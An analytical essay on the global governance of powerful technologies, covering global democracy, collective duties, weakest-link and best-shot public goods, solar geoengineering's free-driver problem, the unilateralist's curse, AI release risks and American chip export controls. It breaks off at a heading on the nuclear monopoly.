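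List and Koenig-Archibugi give much of the credit to deliberation. Supporters of a strong court made little use of threats or rewards. They organised regional conferences and sought open discussion with other delegates, while campaign groups gave small delegations legal advice and free translations. The conference chair helped by offering a single package with some concessions. But many of the new supporters were governments that had taken no clear position before, so the talks may have persuaded more undecided governments than opponents. List and Koenig-Archibugi also treat each government's position as a stand-in for its people's views, which they admit is questionable. The United States, China and Russia have never become members. A court can do useful work without them, but an agreement on advanced weapons without those three countries would fail the test of reach.

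Sceptics sum up their case as "no global demos, no global democracy", a slogan adapted from one that critics first used about the European Union. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini distinguishes four possible meanings of the slogan and accepts only one.

One possible objection to global democracy is that it is undesirable because no decisions apply to everyone. Valentini answers that border controls limit everybody's movement and that climate change affects everybody's interests. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that equal votes would be unfair because people's stakes are unequal. A resident of the Maldives, for example, has more to lose from rising seas than a resident of Britain. Valentini would give people a say in proportion to their stakes, and accepts that they will sometimes disagree about what their stakes are.

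Valentini agrees with the sceptics that, in another sense, global democracy is infeasible now. If a democratic world climate body adopted the rule that polluters pay and ordered the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives, the American government would almost certainly refuse. People in different countries do not yet trust each other enough, or share enough principles, to accept such rulings.

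The slogan could also mean that global democracy will never be feasible. Valentini replies that Canada and India sustain democracy among very diverse peoples, though both are far smaller than the world, and that global parties could help voters follow complicated issues, as national parties do. Finally, the slogan could mean that pursuing global democracy is too dangerous, because if peoples form only by struggling against a central despot, a world people would first need a world despot. Valentini thinks a shared threat, such as nuclear war, might unite people instead.

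These replies defend global democracy as a long-term ideal. Valentini requires only that such an ideal is desirable, that nobody has shown it to be out of reach, and that reaching it would not cause excessive moral harm. That standard is reasonable for an ideal, but it offers little help with a technology that may arrive within ten years, for which "infeasible now" is a serious objection.

### Civilisation as an agent

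The philosopher Toby Ord proposes treating humanity as an agent for a different purpose, which is to ask what its character is like. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, he describes this group agent as "comprising all of us over all time". A typical species lasts about a million years, and humanity is about 200,000 years old, so he compares it to an adolescent whose strength is growing faster than its judgement. He calls traits that help humanity, such as prudence and patience, *civilisational virtues*, and traits that hinder it, such as imprudence and impatience, civilisational vices.

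Sandberg takes up the idea and asks whether a civilisation could literally have virtues. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive social structure that coordinates widely over space and time and changes its environment in an organised way for lasting reasons. The largest candidate would be the connected societies of the whole world, though he admits that they may not yet coordinate enough to qualify. His definition settles part of the question in advance, since anything that meets it already does much of what an agent does.

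Sandberg argues that a civilisation's virtues need not be the sum of its members' virtues. Individual scientists can be biased and stubborn, yet science as an institution slowly corrects their mistakes. A civilisation could likewise be patient because its institutions hold back short-term impulses, even if most of its members are impatient. But markets can make a society prosperous without anyone aiming at that, so on most accounts of group virtue they deserve no moral credit for it. Sandberg considers the spread of environmental protection a better candidate for group virtue. Scientists noticed the risks and activists publicised them, then governments and international bodies deliberated and passed laws. This happened partly because people understood the problem and wanted to fix it.

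Autonomy is more demanding, because an autonomous agent controls what it does through reflection and its own choices. Sandberg concludes that humanity can reflect through its institutions but lacks enough control, because states answer to no common authority. He regards the Montreal Protocol, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the International Court of Justice as signs that humanity could gain more control, perhaps with help from AI systems that make coordination easier. He doesn't think this requires a singleton, since a person can be autonomous despite conflicting impulses. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but unlike a person's impulses, states can withdraw from a treaty and act separately.

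Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, acknowledges the objection that "humanity is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He replies that this is true of all collective agents, and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

This reply overlooks the fact that companies and countries, though incoherent to a degree, have people who can act for them. A company has directors who can sign a contract that binds it, and a country has a government. Humanity has nobody who can bind or govern it. Ord also allows for a more modest position, that civilisational virtues may be just a useful way to diagnose weaknesses. A historian can say that humanity was careless with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and mean something true and important, without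 supposing that humanity made any decisions then.

Others distrust even that way of talking. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe describes but does not share the view that only individual people have moral obligations. On that view, talk of what a collective ought to do is at best a grand metaphor and sometimes a dangerous one. One danger is that it spreads blame too widely. It is true in a sense that humanity damaged the ozone layer, but saying so blames India and China for CFCs that came mostly from other countries.

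Treating humanity as a decision-maker can also hide who holds power. Macdonald points out in *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’* that a democracy needs both a people to make decisions and *public power*, the institutions with the means to carry them out. Theorists who argue about where to draw democracy's boundaries have mostly neglected public power. Saying that humanity has decided to ban a technology leaves out who would inspect the laboratories and whom the inspectors would answer to. Anyone can claim to speak for humanity, because humanity has no procedure for contradicting them. The metaphor is fairly harmless when a writer uses it to ask what would be good for everyone, but a government that uses it to justify its own control of a technology deserves much more suspicion.

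### Can humanity have duties before it is organised?

People often say that humanity must prevent nuclear war or control AI. But if "ought" implies "can", and humanity cannot act, it is unclear who has the duty. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held described a case that has shaped the debate. Seven strangers are in a subway car when the second smallest attacks the smallest, beating and strangling him to death while the other five watch for five minutes. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could have, without serious injury to themselves. Held thinks the five had an obligation to act together and share the blame for failing, even though they had no leader or procedure for making decisions.

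The strangers in the carriage are not an agent, but as a group they may still have a duty. Held's example is persuasive because everyone can see what needs doing and it hardly matters who does which part. The philosopher Schmid makes this central, arguing that strangers can be collectively blamed, whether or not they are organised, when they have the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. For most transformative technologies, people lack that knowledge. They disagree about the danger, and a chemist, a customs officer and a head of government would each have to do something different.

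Lawford-Smith denies that unorganised groups have obligations. If it takes three people to push-start a car and your two friends refuse to help, you have no duty to push alone, since the car would not move. At most, you have a duty to push if they will. In the subway case, Lawford-Smith thinks it is enough to say that the individuals should have been alert to one another. When the task is complicated, individuals have duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act, such as signalling that they will cooperate if others do, responding when someone makes the first move, and trying to persuade the reluctant.

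This idea of a duty to organise comes from Stephanie Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). In *Group duties*, Collins later calls sets of agents with no shared goals or decision procedure "combinations", and holds that they cannot bear duties. On that account, a claim about what humanity owes needs to be restated as a claim about what its members owe.

Wringe defends the opposite view. He argues that a debtor with no cash still has a duty to repay a loan if he can go to the bank, so having a duty may require only that one can become able to fulfil it. He adds that nobody has shown that the world's population could not organise itself. He also thinks humanity can have a duty even though it can't hear or respond to a moral demand, because its members can. In a theatre, the demand for quiet applies to young children, but we address it to their parents, who must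 get the children to be quiet. Wringe's political example is Germany in 1945. If the German people had a duty to bring Nazi officials to trial, no individual German could carry it out, and no state existed that could. But individual Germans could help build a state with a just legal system.

Unlike the debtor, who can walk to the bank himself, humanity can organise itself only through what particular people do. Wringe accepts this, which brings him close to his opponents. Lawford-Smith says they agree that individuals should organise but disagree about why. Wringe derives the individual duties from a duty of humanity's, while Lawford-Smith and Collins derive them from the good that an organised group could do. So if a catastrophe happened because nobody organised, Wringe could say that humanity had failed in its duty. Lawford-Smith could say only that many people had failed to take the steps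 open to them, and admits that this is unsatisfying.

Neither view gives much guidance on who should do what. Lawford-Smith also concedes that everyone might signal willingness and still fail to agree on aims, roles or leaders. But duties to organise rule out one common excuse. According to *Distributing Collective Obligation*, a member of a group with a duty may hold back only if she reasonably doubts that the others will do their part and stands ready to act in case they do. By that standard, a government cannot excuse itself just because its rivals will not restrain a technology. It must also be prepared to restrain its own work if they do.

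How much a government achieves by being ready to hold back if others do depends on the incentives. In an assurance game, credibly announcing this readiness makes the others more likely to hold back, and may remove the only obstacle to cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government still gains by breaking its word, so a duty to organise would have to include helping to set up inspections and penalties that make cheating unprofitable.

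## Which problems need action by everyone, and which do not?

Only some dangers require every country to act. One country with a good rocket could push an asteroid off course and protect everybody, but a disease can remain a threat to all countries if even one has poor vaccination. Economists have studied this kind of difference since the 1960s, starting with whether towns, provinces or nations should provide street lights, schools or an army.

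### Matching decisions to their effects

The usual starting point is *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1969). According to *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures*, the principle is that the area that benefits from a policy should match the territory of the government that runs and pays for it. If the territory is too small, the government ignores the outsiders who benefit and does too little. If it is too large, people who get nothing have to help pay. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, pointed out that different services benefit different areas, so the principle calls for many overlapping jurisdictions. A single household might belong to a school district, a river authority and a nation.

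Wallace Oates's *decentralisation theorem* of 1972 is more precise. It makes three assumptions about a public good:

- It benefits only the people of the district that provides it.
- It costs a local government no more than it would cost the central one.
- The central government would provide the same amount everywhere.

If these conditions hold, and each district chooses the efficient amount for its own residents, local provision is always at least as good as central provision, because any district could choose the uniform central amount at the same cost. If one town wants at most ten delivery drones an hour overhead and another would accept fifty, a national limit of thirty suits neither.

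*A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016) gives the main conditions as no spillovers (effects on people outside the district) and no economies of scale. The assumption of uniformity is also open to question, because a central government can treat districts differently. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes a later approach by Besley and Coate, who look for the drawbacks of centralisation in how legislators bargain.

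Under Olson's principle, a problem whose effects cross every border, such as the damage from CFCs, is a task for the whole world. Oates's theorem no longer shows that local decisions are better in such a case, because its first assumption fails, but it does not show that a central decision would be better either. A single rule can still suit some countries badly, which is partly why the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time. Both ideas also assume that somebody can assign each task to the right level, and nobody can do that for the world.

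Neither idea determines how many countries have to act. Everyone would benefit from deflecting an asteroid, so by Olson's principle everyone should share in the decision and the cost, even though one country could deflect it alone.

### Three ways of adding up effort

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) showed that other rules matter in practice. He imagined a circular island where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. In a storm the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the rest of the wall is. With other goods, only the largest contribution counts. If three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1 units of effort, the result is 9 when contributions add up, 1 when only the smallest counts and 5 when only the largest counts.

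| Type of problem | Formula | Result | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 9 | Cutting greenhouse gases | Most of the large contributors |
| Weakest link | *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | 1 | Eradicating a disease | Everyone |
| Best shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | 5 | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable country, or a few |

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods in much the same way.

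With greenhouse gases, a unit of effort counts equally whoever makes it. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from Ohio or Gujarat. The two larger contributors in the table supply 8 of the 9 units, so a coalition of those two can provide most of the effort without the third. But each country is tempted to free-ride, and outsiders can cancel the gains by emitting more. The right level is therefore a coalition that includes most large emitters, and the wider the better. Whether it would hold together depends on what its members would gain by leaving.

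In a *weakest-link problem*, the outcome for all depends on the actor who does least. If three countries contribute 1, 3 and 5 units, the result is 1, and six of the nine units are wasted. But if the strongest country gives two of its units to the weakest, all three contribute 3, and the result rises to 3 with no extra effort overall. Rich countries had this motive to help poorer ones eliminate smallpox, because every country had to guard against the disease's return as long as it survived anywhere. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* describes the eradication of smallpox as perhaps the greatest global public good ever provided. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and after that vaccination could stop everywhere.

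Weakest-link problems need action by every country, since a single gap can spoil the result, but they don't always require a world authority. Money and technicians may be enough if the weakest country is poor, but they won't be if it is unwilling, and enforcement then becomes the main difficulty.

One successful effort is enough to deflect an asteroid on course for Earth. NASA tested the technique in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos, which shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. *Resources* argues that if a massive asteroid were due in 25 years, a single country would have enough reason to pay for the whole defence. A few countries might prefer to share the cost, but they wouldn't need a worldwide agreement. Other countries might still want a say, since a rocket that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards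 it.

The three types also give countries different reasons to free-ride. A weakest-link problem is close to an assurance game, because the country that contributes least lowers the result for itself and everyone else. In a best-shot problem, each capable country would rather leave the job to another. Suppose deflecting an asteroid costs 10 and is worth 100 to each of two countries. If one country acts, the other gets 100 by doing nothing and 90 by acting too. If one does nothing, the other gets 90 by acting and 0 by doing nothing. So each wants to act only if the other won't, and they may lose time while each waits.

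Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using people who chose their contributions one after another. As predicted, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. Heavy free-riding is less worrying in a best-shot problem, though, because one contributor can be enough. The greater danger is that no single country values the good above its cost, as with a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects countries too poor to develop one.

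Many real problems lie between these extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) describes a *weaker-link* good as one where the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones still help. Controlling an epidemic is an example, since a country with good hospitals and border checks can partly protect itself from a neighbour's failures. Under the pure weakest-link rule, countries can get stuck at any of several common levels of effort, because none gains by doing more alone. Cornes finds that a weaker-link good has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of contributions that no country would want to change alone, which makes the outcome more predictable.

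### When one country can cool the planet

In all these cases, the worry is that countries will do too little. With some other technologies, the worry is that they will do too much. *Solar geoengineering* would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely from particles that aircraft spray into the stratosphere. Volcanoes do the same. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a year or two.

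Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, assumed that cooling the planet through geoengineering would cost around $8 billion a year, far less than cutting emissions. At that price, a country that felt threatened by heat could afford to do it alone. Countries that wanted less cooling would get more than they wanted, since reversing it would be difficult. Weitzman calls this a *free-driver* problem, because the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. As with a best-shot good, the overall level equals the largest contribution, *X* = max(*x*ᵢ), but here that contribution may be harmful.

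Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5°C of cooling. If each is free to act, the world gets 1.5°C. To find out what would be best overall, Weitzman assumes that each person's loss grows with the distance between the cooling they want, *x*, and the cooling they get, *y*. The loss is λ(*y* − *x*) if there is too much cooling and (1 − λ)(*x* − *y*) if there is too little. He sets λ at ¾, so an excess of one degree is three times as bad as a shortfall of one degree.

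If the world cools slightly further, everyone who already had enough loses at the rate λ, and everyone who wanted more gains at the rate 1 − λ. If *F* is the share of people who already have enough, the losses and gains balance when λ*F* = (1 − λ)(1 − *F*), which simplifies to *F* = 1 − λ. With λ at ¾, cooling should stop at the level that satisfies the most cautious quarter of the world's people, which is 0.2°C in the example. The total loss, counting one person from each country, is 0.625 at 0.2°C, 0.675 with no cooling, and 3.6 at the free driver's 1.5°C. In this example, a complete ban would be nearly as good as the best policy and far better than leaving each country free to act.

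Weitzman's main result is that a voting rule would lead to the same level. Raising the amount of cooling would need three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it would need only a quarter. Starting from zero, four of the five countries would vote for 0.2°C, and the increase would pass. Only three would then vote to go on to 0.4°C, and only one would vote to return to zero, so neither change would pass. Weitzman proposes a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive that can penalise countries for disobeying, and a court.

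The rule has two advantages. Countries don't have to agree first on who pays, which is usually the hardest part of negotiating emission cuts. Unlike the premise-based votes discussed earlier, it also gives them no reason to lie about how much cooling they want, because exaggerating cannot move the result in a country's favour.

But the model assumes that a given error hurts everyone equally. A country facing famine from heat may have much more at stake than one whose winters would be slightly colder, and the rule doesn't account for that difference. The model also assumes that people disagree only about the amount of cooling. Lazard (2026) explains in *Planetary Power* that cooling the planet also changes rainfall, and that for some regions climate models give conflicting predictions about whether rain would increase or decrease. The effects depend on where and when the aircraft spray. Once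 countries care about these effects too, their preferences may not fit on a line, and majority votes could again cycle without settling on an option. Weitzman admits that the proposal is naive and that he has no good answer to why states would accept such votes as binding.

Cooling the planet alone may also be harder than Weitzman supposed. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered lowering the global temperature by 1°C by mid-century, a pace they regard as unwise. This would need one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and up to several hundred special high-altitude aircraft, none of which exists yet. They put the cost at tens of billions of dollars a year.

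Horton and colleagues think that about ten states could develop such aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and Britain. They judge that only the United States and China could keep up the programme against strong opposition, and that the others could be deterred or stopped. This judgement depends on a theory about superpowers and on the assumption that those two will remain far ahead until mid-century. The paper leaves open whether either superpower could stop the other. Research reported in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also finds it unlikely that a rogue actor could take control of the climate.

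A lone country would also have to keep spraying for as long as the warming it was offsetting lasted, because the particles fall out of the air within about two years, according to the Climate Systems Engineering initiative's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026). That would give opponents decades to apply sanctions or attack airfields. Powerful countries also face pressures that are likely to weaken their incentive to act alone, according to SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*. Smaller schemes would be easier. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* reports that modified aircraft could spray at lower altitudes over the poles. So the free-driver problem probably involves fewer countries than Weitzman thought, at least for large and rapid cooling, but even two free drivers could cause a serious conflict.

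No government has yet tried to cool the planet in this way, and there is no agreement on who may. Governments have put two resolutions on the subject to the UN Environment Assembly, which adopted neither. But interest is growing. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate, and Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found them deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. In *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026), two former government insiders said American and European policymakers were considering the technology but would not yet say so publicly.

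Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £57 million on 26 research projects, including a few small outdoor experiments, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. Some American politicians want to ban SRM research, a ban that the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) opposes. A national ban can stop experiments at home but would not stop another country from using aircraft for SRM.

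Private companies have entered the field too. Make Sunsets, in California, sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons of sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. Stardust, a more ambitious Israeli-American company, hopes to sell to governments and had raised $75 million by September 2026 (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its particles are made of silica and calcium carbonate. The company claims that they cannot harm the ozone layer, according to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told Heatmap that the system would be ready by the end of the decade.

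Even with a ready-made system, Stardust could not cool the planet by itself, since it would still need a government's aircraft, airfields and protection. But the system could make more countries technically able to do so. Stardust seems aware of the political problem. In May 2026 it published a paper on how several states might coordinate their spraying, circulated by Geoengineering News (2026) in *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle*. Still, a company that earns money from spraying has an interest in finding the keenest buyer, and in Weitzman's model that buyer sets the level for everyone.

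### When many well-meaning actors can each make a mistake

A free driver imposes its own preferences on others, but too much action can also come from actors who all want the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member could take some step alone, such as releasing an organism or publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants to act only if the step would benefit everyone, but has to estimate whether it would. If the step is harmful, the member most likely to take it is the one who most overestimates its benefits.

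They call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. One of the original paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a rich landowner. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, where there were almost none. Austin imported a dozen or two because he expected them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

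If each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations able to cool the planet. If each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If only the ten states on Horton's list could do it, the figure would fall to 40 per cent, and if only the United States and China could, to just under 10 per cent. More care by each nation also helps, but even if each of the twenty had only a 1 per cent chance of wrongly acting, the chance that at least one would is still 18 per cent.

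The formula assumes that the actors err independently. If all twenty relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to make the same mistake. The chance of at least one error would then be lower than 64 per cent, but the actors would be less likely to catch the error by consulting one another.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which members of such a group should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The simplest of the three ways they suggest to do this is for members to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail if people still disagree when they have the same facts, or if the evidence is itself the dangerous information.

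Another approach needs no communication. Each member asks what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, since that is when the member's own decision changes the outcome. In the paper's main example, the true value and the error in each estimate both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Real decisions rarely involve such precise numbers, but a government that knows others could act and have chosen not to has good reason to doubt its own judgement.

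The remaining approach is for members to defer to the group when they act, whatever they privately believe. Members can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or at least imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists halted research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. They resumed it under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

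Deferring to others works even when it falls far short of a worldwide vote. In the example with twenty actors, requiring one other member to agree independently lowers the chance of a mistake from 64 to 26 per cent, and requiring two others to agree lowers it to about 8 per cent. A small group of countries that check one another's decisions may therefore prevent honest mistakes nearly as well as the whole world would, provided they think independently and nobody outside the group can act.

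Giving every member a veto creates the opposite danger. Suppose twenty states must all ratify a beneficial treaty, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 64 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and mention the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members, though some of those reflect national interests rather than honest errors. Requiring everyone to agree before anyone acts protects against reckless action but also makes it hard to agree on restraint.

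*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, criticizes the principle, arguing that unilateral action usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, but add that past societies often discouraged independent action too much, in which case the curse may have been a useful correction. The principle also leaves open whether everyone affected should vote, or only those able to act.

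This criticism is strongest for actions that others can correct or survive. Newspapers can publish a reply to a misleading leak, and a society that benefits from many small experiments can withstand some that go badly. The criticism is weak when the action is releasing a self-replicating organism.

### One technology, several problems

Advanced AI poses several of these types of problem at once. Safety research resembles a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable test for whether a system is deceiving its users and publishes it, others can use it. There is still a case for several attempts, because nobody knows beforehand which approach will succeed. If twenty teams each have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding such a test, the chance that at least one finds it is 64 per cent. The chance that at least one developer releases a system recklessly rises with the number of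 developers in the same way.

The misuse of freely downloadable models resembles a weakest-link problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. If nineteen developers withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and the twentieth publishes an equally capable one, the first nineteen have achieved little by holding back. Restrictions on release therefore have to cover every developer able to make such a model, which may be a handful at first and many more once it becomes cheaper to build. Other precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, can make a release less dangerous but don't prevent it.

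A developer who publishes such a model may sincerely believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, so this is also a case of the unilateralist's curse. Asking other developers to check that judgement could prevent an honest mistake, but stopping a developer who wants the advantages of release and doesn't care about the harm requires penalties. Even safety research is not purely a best-shot problem. One successful laboratory may be enough to discover and publish a safety test, but the protection it provides depends on whether the least careful developer uses it.

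Whether one state, a coalition or all of humanity must act depends on the problem rather than the technology. A government that wants better methods for making AI safe can start paying for research today, and would lose time by waiting for a treaty. But it would need the cooperation of every country where someone could build and release a dangerous model to keep one off the internet.

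## How far can a single state steer on its own?

A government can start quickly because it already has the powers it needs. It can pass laws that bind even the people who voted against it, raise taxes to fund work that no customer would pay for, and send police to those who refuse to comply. It also has established ways to resolve disagreements. Once a legislature has voted or a court has ruled, officials usually carry out the decision even if they disagree with it.

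The United States used all these powers on nuclear technology within a few years. During the Second World War it spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project employed some 130,000 people at its peak, and most members of Congress did not know what the money was for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made the government the sole owner of the nuclear material that bombs require. It also made ideas about bomb design secret as soon as anyone had them, and allowed the death penalty for the worst breaches. No international body has had comparable powers over a technology.

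A well-run state is good at enforcing rules inside its borders, and its courts and elections give some protection against abuse. It has more trouble making consistent decisions in time and changing what people do abroad.

### Divided governments

Government agencies have different tasks and different allies, and they can work against one another. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive technologies companies may sell abroad. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose wider job is to promote American business. In 2026 the bureau was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with computing power from American AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, recounts reports that Commerce paused the investigation after the chief lawyer of the chipmaker Nvidia contacted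 the bureau. Commerce then held off for months, although the Treasury Secretary and others wanted it to act, and blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November.

By then, other parts of the government had taken over some of the Bureau of Industry and Security's work. On 15 November the bureau announced a major new rule on AI chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

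Elections also discourage precautions, because a politician who pays for one today may have left office before it does any good. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. It is probably even harder to win support for precautions against a new technology, because voters have never seen the disaster those precautions are meant to prevent.

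Legislatures are also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

The president can move faster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave the leading AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, and that the administration already operates what amounts to an approval system for new models. But a later president can usually drop such arrangements as easily as this one created them.

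Even a united government may know too little to steer the technology. Companies know far more about their own products than officials do, and they have reasons not to share all of it. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what the companies' unreleased models could do. These groups want stricter regulation, so they have an interest in stressing the gap. New legal powers would not close it by themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to make developers pass a government check before releasing a model. It concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Roughly five companies are at the frontier, so government testers might check models faster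 and more independently than a new private testing industry would.

### Rules that spread through trade

A state with a large market can influence foreign companies without any authority over their governments. *The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, describes how European Union rules spread this way to countries that never agreed to them. The EU is a coalition of 27 states, but it regulates its market as one body, and a large state can use its own market in the same way.

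Suppose a company sells 10 million devices a year in the EU and 30 million elsewhere, and an EU safety rule adds €2 to the cost of each device that meets it. Meeting the rule on the devices sold elsewhere would cost €60 million a year. If a separate production line for those devices would cost €100 million a year, the company will build all its devices to the EU standard. It then has a reason to ask its own government for the same rule, because local competitors that don't sell in the EU can still sell cheaper devices.

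The EU's 2022 rule on phone chargers worked much like this. It required new phones to use a type of socket called USB-C. Apple had opposed the rule, but in 2023 it began putting the socket in new iPhones worldwide.

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, and the regulator must have the expertise and the will to write strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, making different versions for different places must be impractical or too expensive for companies. If the separate production line in the example cost only €20 million, the company would make two versions, and the rule would not change what it sells elsewhere.

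AI only partly meets the last condition. A company can easily switch off a feature for European users, and in 2024 Meta kept some of its new models out of the EU. Rules about how developers train or test a model may spread further, because training a second model is very expensive. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are plans for managing the risks of their most powerful models. This is weak evidence for a Brussels effect, though, because several companies had published such plans before the EU's AI Act became law in 2024.

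Access to a market also matters only to those who want to sell there. The AI Act does not cover systems made purely for military use, and trade rules would have little influence on a foreign government's secret laboratory or a developer who gives a model away.

### Controlling a bottleneck

A state may have more power over a rival if it controls something the rival can't do without. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that networks of finance, data and production tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. One such hub is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange payments abroad. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, after American pressure, the EU made SWIFT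 disconnect many Iranian banks.

The supply chain for advanced chips has even narrower bottlenecks. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. These machines contain American parts, and since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell them to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The restrictions also apply outside American territory, to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But the United States would have found it harder to keep ASML's machines out of China without Dutch cooperation.

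Chinese companies soon got round the chip restrictions by renting time in other countries on the best chips, which they could not buy. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies got as much as a quarter of their computing power this way, most notably from Malaysia. The rule of November 2026, which came four years after the restrictions began, closes what McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes as a loophole.

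A US rule now requires data centres that use advanced American chips to get a licence before providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is an American company. To enforce it, officials need to know who is behind each rental contract. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't enforce even its existing controls without checks like those banks make on their customers.

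Using a bottleneck also tends to weaken it. A country that loses access has a strong reason to make its own substitute, and the companies that lose its business have a reason to lobby for an exception. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues against tighter controls on the grounds that they would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but the argument could still be right.

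### The American nuclear monopoly

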